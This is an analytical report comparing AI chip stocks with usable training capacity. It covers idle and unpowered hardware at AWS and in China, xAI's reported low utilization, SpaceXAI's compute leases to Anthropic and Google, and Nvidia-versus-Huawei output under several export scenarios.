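Share running = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor ^ years between delivery and switching on)

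Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026, which would make the total stock at least 2.15 times as large within a year. The table applies that growth rate to different delays.

| Delay between delivery and switching on | Share of the stock running |
|---|---|
| Three months | 83% |
| Six months | 68% |
| Nine months | 56% |
| One year | 47% |

During a boom, the backlog of unpowered chips can therefore grow even if builders work as fast as ever.

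In October 2026, Business Insider reported from internal emails that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, was receiving Nvidia racks that it could not yet switch on. According to the August emails, as recounted in Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), AWS expected about $5 billion of racks that month and another $3 billion of GB300 racks every month for the foreseeable future. Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but not enough electricity, so finished racks waited in warehouses. At least one team had no clear forecast for getting its racks into data centres.

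Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installing it, according to 龙, in *连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. Under a newer process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership before the racks reach a data centre, because it fears losing them to competitors. This adds chips to Amazon's stock sooner without adding computing power.

The $5 billion covers expected deliveries, so the amount in storage could be much smaller. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that the emails do not establish that all the racks were idle or that Amazon had no plan for them. An Amazon spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep hardware close to where the company will install it.

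The deliveries were still large. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the Colossus 2 site implies about $32,000 per H100e, including the building and cooling. At that price, $5 billion buys 155,000 H100e. Using only the price of a B300, about $40,000, gives 310,000 H100e, which is too high because a rack contains much more than GPUs. One month's delivery was therefore probably near the size of Colossus 1, xAI's first large site. A full rack can draw up to 142 kilowatts, according to Nvidia documents cited by IBTimes UK, so these racks would need roughly 120 to 250 megawatts. The later deliveries would need another 75 to 150 megawatts a month.

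Power supply is slow to catch up. An AWS executive told staff that west Texas had so few plumbers and electricians that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers for the two or three years the projects take. Reportedly, AWS managers promised Amazon's chief executive in 2023 that the capacity shortage would end by 2027, but the company now expects demand to exceed capacity that year too.

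#### Estimates for the whole industry

Amazon is probably not the only company with this problem, but estimates for the industry are much weaker than the documents about Amazon. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres will face a power shortfall of 32 gigawatts, or 34 percent, through 2028. Developers may respond by ordering fewer chips, so the shortfall may not lead to unpowered chips. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimates that companies have $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips in storage or without power.

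Epoch AI estimated chip spending at about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so Zitron's figure of $200 billion to $300 billion would pay for three to five quarters of chips at that rate. Spending has risen since, which shortens the implied delay, but the delay would probably still be longer than the one or two quarters that Epoch AI assumes.

Rental prices suggest that powered chips are scarce. 龙 reports that an index of hourly B200 rents stood at $6.01 in October 2026, about 40 percent above its January low of $4.29. If data centres outside China had many working GPUs without customers, rents would more likely have fallen.

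#### Counting by site instead of by sale

Chips can also lose power after installation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) tracks that site using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its estimate reached 276,000 H100e in July 2025, then fell to 209,000 in September, when images showed that workers had removed some chillers and that a new substation still seemed unconnected. The estimate returned to 276,000 in November. For several weeks, about a quarter of the site's capacity apparently could not run, although the owner's stock of chips had not changed.

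Counting chips by site comes closer to usable capacity than counting chips sold, because Epoch AI includes a site's compute only when the power and cooling seem to be in place. But Epoch AI's site records cover only some of the world's chips, and the dates in them are outside estimates.

Estimating a site's chips from its power supply introduces another error. Rod Evans, an Nvidia vice president, says that a customer who contracts for 100 megawatts will get 93 with a bit of luck. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports him saying that a typical site uses 20 percent of its power for cooling, distribution and conversion, and loses 10 percent to badly configured racks, failures and restarts. Nvidia is designing data centres meant to recover these losses, so it has a reason to stress them. The 10 percent also overlaps with goodput losses, so an analyst should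 subtract only one of them.

### Idle data centres in China

Reports from China in 2025 described data centres that, unlike Amazon's, had power but lacked customers. Local governments and investors there announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese news outlets reporting that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July, Reuters reported that the centres were running at an estimated 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

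Many Chinese companies gave up training their own large models, so the data centres lost customers that their developers had expected. Developers had also built many centres in remote western provinces, where electricity is cheap but the distance to users adds delay, making the chips poorly suited to serving chatbots.

These rates describe only China's newly built public and speculative centres. Large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance may use their own chips far more heavily. The reports do not make clear whether "utilization" means the share of chips rented or the share of time the chips were busy. Both reports are more than a year old, and demand for running models has grown since, so the idle share may now be lower.

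An idle chip in a working data centre is easier to put to use than a rack in a warehouse, since the owner only needs a workload to run on it. But China's idle chips are scattered over hundreds of small centres, so counting them in full would overstate the largest model China could train with them. Leaving them out would understate how much computing it could do in a year.

### The xAI memo

The best-known figure for a whole fleet comes from xAI, the Grok developer that SpaceX bought in February 2026. In April, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, told staff in a memo that the training performance of the company's compute was "embarrassingly low". He planned to improve it significantly within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

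The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11 percent in recent weeks and that the company had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. Business Insider saw the memo but did not publish an MFU figure. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11 percent was appallingly low, though most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40 percent. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* reports a target of 50 percent without giving a source or a deadline.

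Two news organizations therefore support the claim that performance was poor, but the 11 percent figure depends on one unnamed person and needs some interpretation.

#### What 11 percent could mean

An MFU of 11 percent means that xAI's 550,000 GPUs did as much useful arithmetic as about 60,000 would do at their theoretical peak, which no real GPU sustains. Mujtaba misreads the figure to mean that xAI was using only about 60,000 of its GPUs. Meta's Llama 3 run had an MFU of about 40 percent even though all of its 16,384 GPUs were working. At 40 percent, which is a well-run rate, it would take about 150,000 GPUs to do the same work as xAI's fleet.

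The memo's figure may also combine slow chips with idle ones. The Information explains low utilization partly by pauses, when GPU use drops while researchers study the results of one experiment and decide on the next. If xAI averaged over its whole fleet, several situations would give the same 11 percent:

| Share of chips busy | MFU of the busy chips | MFU of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 11% |
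| 50% | 22% | 11% |
| 27.5% | 40% | 11% |

A company whose chips are all busy but running at 11 percent of peak FLOP/s needs better software, networks or job designs, while one with mostly idle chips needs more work for them or someone to rent them.

There is some evidence of idle chips. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that internal documents showed xAI using less than half of Colossus's capacity the year before, according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete*. If the same was true in the spring of 2026, and if the memo's 11 percent included idle chips, the busy chips would have averaged more than 22 percent, close to the 25 percent average that Pedersen and colleagues found across 608 training jobs. Both conditions are guesses, so this shows only that the memo is compatible with fairly ordinary performance on the working chips.

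The "less than half" is probably the share of GPUs with a job running. Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre research body, also considers this share a poor guide to how fully a job uses a chip. The same fleet can therefore have an occupancy of just under 50 percent and an MFU of 11 percent.

The choice of peak speed could account for another factor of two. If xAI divided by its chips' 8-bit peak, 11 percent would equal about 22 percent of the 16-bit peak that most published figures use. Including reinforcement learning jobs would also lower the result, because generating text uses little of a chip's peak. None of the press accounts specifies which chips, formats or jobs the memo covered.

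#### The comparison with Meta and Google

Several articles compare xAI's 11 percent with 43 percent at Meta and 46 percent at Google. Mujtaba presents the Meta and Google figures as the companies' utilization rates but gives no source or date. They match the top of Meta's published range for Llama 3 (2024) and Google's published result for PaLM (2022), both of which describe single training runs. If they come from those runs, the articles are comparing xAI's average over several weeks, and perhaps over a whole fleet, with the steady speed of two carefully tuned runs.

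Neither Meta nor Google has published an MFU for all its GPUs, so xAI's MFU is better compared with the averages of 20 to 25 percent for ordinary jobs. It was roughly half of those averages, and about a quarter of the level that the Meta and Google figures suggest. Even those averages cover only training jobs that were running, so they leave out idle chips.

#### Whether mixed chips explain it

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* applies the 11 percent figure to Colossus 1 alone and attributes it to the site's mix of chip generations, which makes faster chips wait for slower ones.

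The chip counts do not fit that account. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 230,000 GPUs and records two blocks of 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 by early April 2026. The total of 450,000 is close to The Information's figure of about 500,000 for the company, so the 11 percent probably describes the whole fleet. More than half of these GPUs were Blackwells, which also contradicts Mujtaba's statement that the fleet consisted of H100s and H200s.

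Mixing chip types also has too small an effect to explain an MFU of 11 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, and the B200 is faster. If one job ran on all of them at the H100's pace, the site could still reach about 83 percent of its combined 16-bit peak. Mixing would then lower an MFU of 40 percent to 33 percent.

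Later reporting pointed to the network. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Ageing network equipment and the mixture of chips made matters worse. Light crosses 10 miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone is unlikely to have been the main problem. A link with too little bandwidth, as in the earlier two-site example, could slow a training run far more.

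xAI also had less work for the chips than it had planned. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian account of the Bloomberg report, adds that Grok app downloads fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. January's figure was unusually high, which explains part of the fall.

#### After the memo

Nicolls's two months ended in June, but later press accounts do not give a new MFU, so it is unclear whether xAI came near 50 percent. SpaceX said in a May stock market filing that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, where all the chips are Blackwells. In August, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, threatened to dismiss employees who wasted GPUs and, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. By then the company was renting out much of its capacity.

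### Experiments, final runs and service

Even a fully powered and busy fleet may do little of the training that produces a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research and development money went to experiments and unreleased models, which left less than 36 percent of the $7 billion for final training runs.

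Serving users has taken a larger share since then, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that running models takes roughly half of the whole industry's compute spending, according to an analysis by investment bank Mirae Asset that Tom's Hardware describes.

OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Under the 2025 split, roughly half of that, or 870,000 H100e, would have gone to research. If final training runs still took less than half of the research compute, they used fewer than 435,000 H100e. That limit is not far above the 370,000 H100e at Fairwater Atlanta, the largest site OpenAI was using.

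Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 31 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by then, or between 38 and 51 percent of the chips that were running. Other cloud customers, smaller developers and the technology companies' other products use the rest of the running chips.

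If all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, final training runs would take fewer than 1.5 million H100e, or under 8 percent of all the AI compute sold. The other four may divide theirs differently. The estimate also assumes that all of the developers' compute was in use, but the New York Times report on Colossus suggests that some of SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100e stood idle.

Companies could exceed the 8 percent by cutting experiments to enlarge the final run, but they might end up with a worse model, because developers use experiments to learn which designs are worth a large run. They could also move chips from service to training, but they would lose revenue.

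### Chips that one company owns and another uses

Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Anthropic has used it since the two companies signed a deal in May 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. A count by owner still includes the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in SpaceXAI's share.

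SpaceXAI has also rented out much of Colossus 2. The agreement with Anthropic covers about 325,000 GPUs in total, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*. Subtracting the 230,000 at Colossus 1 leaves about 95,000 at Colossus 2. Google agreed in June to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, with the full fee starting in October. Wccftech places most of that capacity at Colossus 2.

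The table lists these leases alongside Epoch AI's estimates for the summer of 2026. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs then, at about 2.5 H100e each.

| Site | Owned by SpaceXAI (H100e) | Rented to Anthropic and Google (H100e) | Left for SpaceXAI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 276,000 | 0 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | about 518,000 | about 594,000 |
| Total | 1,388,000 | about 794,000 | about 594,000 |

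SpaceXAI would thus keep about 43 percent of what it owns at the two sites. Robonomics, an investor's blog, estimated in *SpaceX* that SpaceX had rented out about 40 percent of Colossus 2, assuming the site has 550,000 GPUs in total. With Epoch AI's smaller count, the rented share would be 47 percent.

SpaceXAI's real share may be lower still. Reflection, the developer of Beam, began renting GB300s at Colossus 2 in July for $150 million a month, Wccftech reports. At the price per GPU that Google pays, this would cover about 18,000 GPUs. Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract, which SpaceX expects to do in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK. SpaceXAI is also adding chips, so its share depends on whether it installs them faster than it rents them out.

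#### Different lists of leaders

Ranking companies by the compute they own gives different leaders than ranking them by the compute they use. Only Google and Meta are among both the five largest owners and the five frontier developers whose use Epoch AI estimates. The other three largest owners are Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI, the largest user of the five developers, rents most of its compute, so counting by owner assigns most of the chips it uses to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

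Counting chips by owner can therefore understate or overstate how concentrated compute is. Several owners may rent their chips to one developer, which then controls more compute than any one owner's share suggests. A single large owner may divide its chips among several competing developers, as SpaceXAI now does. National totals have the same problem when Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

Financial transactions can change a count of chips by owner without moving any chips. Amazon is trying to sell about $8 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a separate company that outside investors would finance, and then rent them back, according to a *Financial Times* report that 龙 summarizes. Amazon would own none of that company, so the deal would lower its share in a strict count by owner, although AWS would go on using the chips.

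Analysts who combine the two counts can also double-count chips. For example, adding the chips SpaceXAI owns to the compute Anthropic uses would include the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1 twice.

#### What the tenant gains

Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 to ease limits on its paying customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the site suits that work because serving users does not require all the chips to finish each step together, so mixing chip generations does less harm than in training. The chips may have been worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceXAI, which lacked both the software to train on them efficiently and enough users to keep them busy.

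Colossus 1 can add to Anthropic's training capacity even if it runs no training itself. Its compute equals about 23 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and moving customers' requests there can free chips for training at Anthropic's larger, more uniform sites, such as New Carlisle. An analyst who records only what each site does will miss this effect, so the division between training and serving customers is more useful for a company's whole fleet than for one site.

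#### How long a tenant can count on the chips

Ownership still matters because the owner can take the chips back. Musk wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point", according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. Willison (2026) reports in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk also reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI engages in actions that harm humanity, and points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

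A tenant with 90 days' notice could finish most large training runs before losing its chips. Pre-training Beam took 22 days, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model would have needed about 66 days at the speed Meta reported. Counting chips by user is therefore the better guide to who can train a frontier model in the next few months. Over the next several years, the answer also depends on who owns the chips and on what terms the owner can end the lease.

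## How equal stocks become unequal training capability

A company's compute total includes chips that it rents out, leaves idle or uses inefficiently. These losses change its share of usable capacity only if its rivals lose a different fraction of their compute.

### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose companies A and B each turn some fraction of their chips' peak speed into training. A's share of their combined usable capacity is:

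A's share = (A's stock × A's fraction) ÷ (A's stock × A's fraction + B's stock × B's fraction)

If the two fractions are equal, they cancel, and A's share is its stock divided by the combined stock. An analyst could assume that everyone loses 60 percent or that everyone loses 90 percent and get the same shares. Dividing one company's capacity by the other's gives a simpler rule:

A's capacity ÷ B's capacity = (A's stock ÷ B's stock) × (A's fraction ÷ B's fraction)

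A company with half its rival's stock therefore has to use its chips more than twice as well to come out ahead.

Suppose two companies each have 500,000 identical GPUs. One runs them at an MFU of 11 percent, the figure reported for xAI, and the other at 40 percent, about what Meta reached with Llama 3. The first company's GPUs do as much useful arithmetic as 55,000 GPUs running constantly at peak, and the second's do as much as 200,000. Each company has half of their combined installed FLOP/s, but the first has 22 percent of the usable capacity and the second has 78 percent. At 11 percent, the first company would need about 1.8 million GPUs to match the second.

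The example assumes that both percentages use the same peak speed, cover the same period, average over the whole fleet and describe the same kind of training. The real figures probably do not meet these conditions, because xAI's may include idle chips and Meta's describes one well-tuned run. If the second fleet averaged 25 percent, as ordinary training jobs did in the study by Pedersen and colleagues, it would be equivalent to 125,000 GPUs, and the gap would shrink from 3.6-fold to 2.3-fold.

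Differences in deployment time and goodput can also widen the gap. At the growth rate used earlier, a company that switches on its chips three months after delivery has 83 percent of its stock running, and one that takes nine months has 56 percent. Reflection's goodput on one cluster was 73 percent before it relaunched the job and 92 percent afterwards. Together with an MFU of 40 percent against 25 percent, these differences would give one company about three times as much usable training compute as the other from an equal stock. If the analyst measured the stocks in TPP and the weaker company held B300s, the gap would be about 4.5-fold.

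Few companies would do worse than a competitor on every factor, so the gap in training capability between two competent developers with equal stocks is probably closer to twofold. It can be much larger if one of them does little training or cannot complete a long run.

The effect on a holder's share also depends on its size. This table shows the effect for a holder that uses its chips half as well as everyone else.

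| Share of installed FLOP/s | Share of usable capacity |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 60% |

### Huawei's and Nvidia's output

The largest gap in the published estimates is between the two countries' leading chipmakers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100e. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is worth nearly seven times as much, so its total is about 26 times Huawei's. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its output in H100e is 6 percent of Nvidia's.

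McGuire reached a similar result with different assumptions in December 2025. Even in his aggressive scenario, Huawei makes only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That scenario assumed that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 that year, so McGuire's aggressive scenario is a better guide than his median one.

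These figures cover one year's production. China's stock also includes Nvidia chips that its companies bought legally or smuggled in, so its share of the world's compute, roughly 5 to 10 percent, is larger than Huawei's output alone would make it.

#### Chips with Chinese-made memory

Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. US export controls restrict sales of HBM to China, and Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce it in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will build 430,000 chips in 2026 from HBM it stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in during 2025, and another 80,000 from newly smuggled HBM. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only 240,000 chips, all 950DTs. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower, cheaper memory.

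The gap depends heavily on which chips are counted. The table's middle row and first bandwidth figure are Epoch AI's chip counts multiplied by each chip's specifications.

| Huawei chips counted, 2026 | H100e | Nvidia's lead in compute | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.5 million | 880,000 | 26-fold | about 18-fold |
| 950DTs with Chinese HBM, plus all 950PRs | 495,000 | about 46-fold | about 32-fold |
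| 950DTs with Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | nearly 200-fold | 71-fold |

The first row is the best estimate of what Huawei will ship this year. The last shows how little it could make from Chinese HBM alone, which matters because Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The last row leaves out the 950PR, whose memory may well come from a Chinese supplier, so it understates what China can produce for itself. It also depends on Epoch AI's assumptions that memory factories reach their planned capacity only at the end of the year and that a chip takes five months to finish, which together cut its 2026 estimate of Huawei's output from domestic HBM to a quarter.

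Compute and bandwidth give different answers because the two companies' chips pair their memory with different amounts of arithmetic. Epoch AI breaks Nvidia's lead over Huawei's domestic HBM output into factors:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
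| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

For 2026, the amount of memory explains most of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei. Huawei's 240,000 chips carry 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes in total. If Nvidia's 5.9 million chips all carry 288 gigabytes, as the B300 does, they have 1.7 billion gigabytes, about 74 times as much. Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, but about the same memory bandwidth per gigabyte.

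Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to close much of the supply gap by 2028, while Nvidia's newer chips pull further ahead in speed. More smuggling would help Huawei but leave it behind Nvidia. Even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that scenario implausible and estimates it would cost over $40 billion.

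The whole of Huawei's 2026 output therefore has a rated disadvantage of between 18-fold, for jobs limited by memory bandwidth, and 26-fold, for pre-training.

#### What software adds

Huawei's software could widen Nvidia's lead. In DeepSeek's reported test, the 910C did about a fifth less work per rated operation than the H100. Applying that discount to all of Huawei's chips would raise the lead from 26-fold to about 33-fold. Huawei's own run on a dense model reached an MFU of over 52 percent, which suggests no extra loss. But DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend chips suggests that some developers get much less out of them.

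Nvidia's total needs a discount too. On the MLPerf test with DeepSeek-V3, a Rubin performed about as well as two GB300s, although it counts as 3.5 of them in H100e. If rated speeds overstate Nvidia's output by half, its lead over Huawei falls to about 17-fold. Applying the software discount to Huawei as well raises the lead to about 22-fold. The corrections partly cancel, and none comes close to eliminating Nvidia's lead.

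National totals also don't show how many developers share the chips. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that the chips Huawei planned to produce that year could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations annually. They doubted that this was enough for leading models, because dozens of Chinese developers divide the supply and use much of it to serve customers. If half of those chips trained models at an MFU of 30 percent and 30 developers shared them equally, each developer would have about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a year for experiments and final runs, slightly more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model once.

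### Selling H200s to China

The gap between the countries would shrink much faster if China could buy American chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in December 2025 that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would cut the American lead in compute produced in 2026 to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold, compared with 21-fold to 49-fold without exports or smuggling. The result depends on how many chips Chinese buyers want and whether American companies learn to train in 4 bits.

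#### The basic model

The calculation extends a model from Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which considered the B30A. That report converts all production into B300-equivalents using TPP. It forecasts that US chip companies will make 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumes that American customers get 75 percent of the US-designed chips that do not go to China, and that customers in partner countries get the rest:

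American lead = 0.75 × US-designed chips not sold to China ÷ (Chinese-made chips + US-designed chips China obtains)

With no exports or smuggling, this is 0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000, or 31-fold. The model then varies how many chips China obtains and whether factories can make extra chips to meet Chinese demand. If they cannot, each chip sent to China is one fewer for everyone else. The nine resulting scenarios for the B30A are:

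| What China obtains in 2026 | Lead if supply can grow | Lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No US-designed chips | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of US-designed chips, by smuggling | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| A similar share of all US companies' output | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The first amount smuggled cuts the lead by almost two thirds because China's own production is so small. The 26 percent is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 export controls, and the 45 percent assumes that Chinese companies stockpile chips as they did chipmaking equipment in 2024.

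#### Adjustments for the H200

IFP then adjusts the model for the H200's higher cost per unit of speed. A B300 server does 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 server does 16 quadrillion, so a buyer needs 2.25 times as many H200 servers to match the speed. IFP compares server costs using hourly rental prices and weights the other costs using Epoch AI's data on past training clusters.

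| Part of the cluster | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | Cost with H200s, for the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 87% |
| Network between servers | 19% | 43% |
| Energy | 10% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 145% |

An H200 cluster therefore costs about 50 percent more, and IFP assumes that Chinese spending on H200s buys about 70 percent as much compute as it would on Blackwells. IFP also allows for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some Blackwell smuggling.

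The last adjustment is for 4-bit training. A B300 does three times as many operations a second at 4 bits as at 8, and IFP counts about 70 percent of American compute as able to benefit. If developers use the 4-bit units fully, American compute rises by a factor of about 2.4. IFP assumes that Huawei's current chips and the H200 cannot calculate in 4 bits, so China benefits only through its smuggled Blackwells. The Ascend 950 does have 4-bit units, which makes this assumption somewhat too favourable to the United States.

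A simplified calculation with IFP's inputs illustrates this. It assumes that China spends the amount that would have bought 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, factories can make extra chips, smugglers bring in 4 percent of US-designed chips, and there are no subsidies.

| Millions of B300-equivalents at 8 bits | 8-bit training | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| American customers | 5.17 | 12.4 |
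| China: domestic chips | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| China: H200s | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| China: smuggled Blackwells | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| American lead | 3.9 | 6.6 |

IFP's published figures for the lead in its most favourable scenario are 4.0 and 6.7. In the least favourable scenario, with heavy Chinese buying and fixed supply, the lead falls to 2.1 with 4-bit training and 1.3 without it, though IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.

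#### How much weight the result can bear

These scenarios assume no limit on quantity, whereas under the January 2026 rule BIS reviews H200 licences case by case. The number of chips matters more than the model's finer assumptions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also treats quantity as the most important factor, since several million chips of this class would change China's position far more than a few hundred thousand. It cites IFP's estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year without restrictions. Two million H200s would equal more than twice Huawei's entire 2026 output in H100e, while 300,000 would equal about a third of it.

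Epoch AI's newer estimate for Huawei alone is about 40 percent higher than IFP's forecast for all Chinese companies in 2026. Starting from Epoch's figure would also lower the lead considerably in the scenario without exports. It would affect the export scenarios less, because imported chips make up most of China's total in them.

The model uses rated speeds for both countries. Institute for Progress argues that developers would use B30As about as well as B300s because the chips have a similar balance of arithmetic and memory bandwidth. That is reasonable for two Blackwell chips, but neither report corrects for differences between operators or for Huawei's software. At a lead of 4.0, such differences would hardly affect the ranking. At a lead of 1.3, Chinese companies would pull ahead if they used their chips more than 30 percent better than American companies did, and the American lead would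 double if they used them half as well.

If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026 and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each would have 750,000. McGuire points out that a company could put all of its chips in one data centre, which would have been almost three times as powerful as the largest site when he wrote. Colossus 2 is now the largest, at 1.1 million H100e, so the company's site would be about two thirds as large, but still nearly six times the size of Alibaba's Zhangbei site in January 2026.

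### Three objections

#### A twofold correction cannot overturn a 25-fold gap

If every Huawei chip ran at 52 percent of its peak, the best published result for Ascends, and every Nvidia chip ran at 11 percent, Nvidia's output would still do about five times as much useful arithmetic. An analyst who wants to know which country's chipmakers produce more training capacity therefore does not need to correct for utilization.

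But chipmakers do not train most frontier models, and Nvidia sells its chips to many competing customers. Huawei's entire 2026 output is about half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, though this somewhat overstates Huawei's relative position because OpenAI is also adding chips in 2026. If the Chinese government directed most of Huawei's chips to one developer, that developer would be much closer to any single American rival than the 25-fold gap implies, and a twofold difference in utilization would then matter.

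#### Owners can repair low utilization

Installed FLOP/s can be defended as the right measure because it shows what an owner could do after fixing its software and networks. There is good evidence that such fixes work. Nvidia raised model FLOP/s utilization (MFU) on the H100 from 34 to 54 percent in 11 months without changing the chips, and Huawei raised MFU on its mixture-of-experts run from 19 to 30 percent. Pilz and colleagues include sites with weak networks in their data because owners can usually replace the network for 10 to 20 percent of the site's total cost.

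This matters less over longer periods. If the company at 11 percent improves steadily to 40 percent over a year and then stays there, it does 64 percent as much work in that year as a rival that was at 40 percent throughout, and 88 percent as much over three years. The stock is therefore a fair guide to what a company can do over several years, but a poor one to the next model it trains.

The gains from fixing inefficiencies are also limited. The best large runs reach 40 to 55 percent of the 16-bit peak, so a company already at 40 percent has little left to gain, while one at 11 percent could gain four- or fivefold.

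Huawei's software may improve faster than its age suggests. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers short of chips push Ascends to their limits, report the problems they find, and help Huawei fix them. Huawei has published the code for many parts of CANN, and the Ascend 950 adds hardware support for CUDA's style of programming. Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese labs choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

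An owner can also decide that repair is not worth the trouble, as SpaceXAI did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which then benefited from the chips' potential.

#### Better algorithms can offset weaker hardware

If a developer can train an equally good model with half the operations, it needs only half the usable capacity. DeepSeek is the usual example of efficient training. The Institute for Progress credits it with matching the efficiency of American competitors in early 2025, despite its worse access to chips.

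A published algorithm cancels out of the ratio, as a shared loss does, because both sides can use it. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too. Epoch AI makes the same point about possible advances that would reduce the need for memory bandwidth, since they would ease Nvidia's constraints as well as Huawei's.

Better algorithms can make up for less usable capacity only if rivals cannot copy them. Algorithmic progress is estimated at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would need a lead of about seven months to offset a twofold disadvantage in usable capacity, and about 2.6 years to offset a 26-fold one. A company that keeps its methods secret could plausibly hold a seven-month lead, but a 2.6-year lead is much less plausible, particularly since developers find new algorithms by running experiments on the same scarce chips. According to McGuire,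 DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2.

### When the corrections change who ranks first

To overtake the leader, a rival must use its chips better by a factor larger than the ratio of the leader's stock to its own. The table compares this ratio across several pairs, using Epoch AI's end-of-2025 estimates of the companies' stocks.

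| Leader and rival | Leader's compute ÷ rival's |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.1 |
| United States and China, lowest H200 scenario | 1.3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.5 |
| OpenAI and Meta | 1.8 |
| OpenAI and SpaceXAI | 2.8 |
| United States and China, highest H200 scenario | 6.7 |
| Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 output | 26 |

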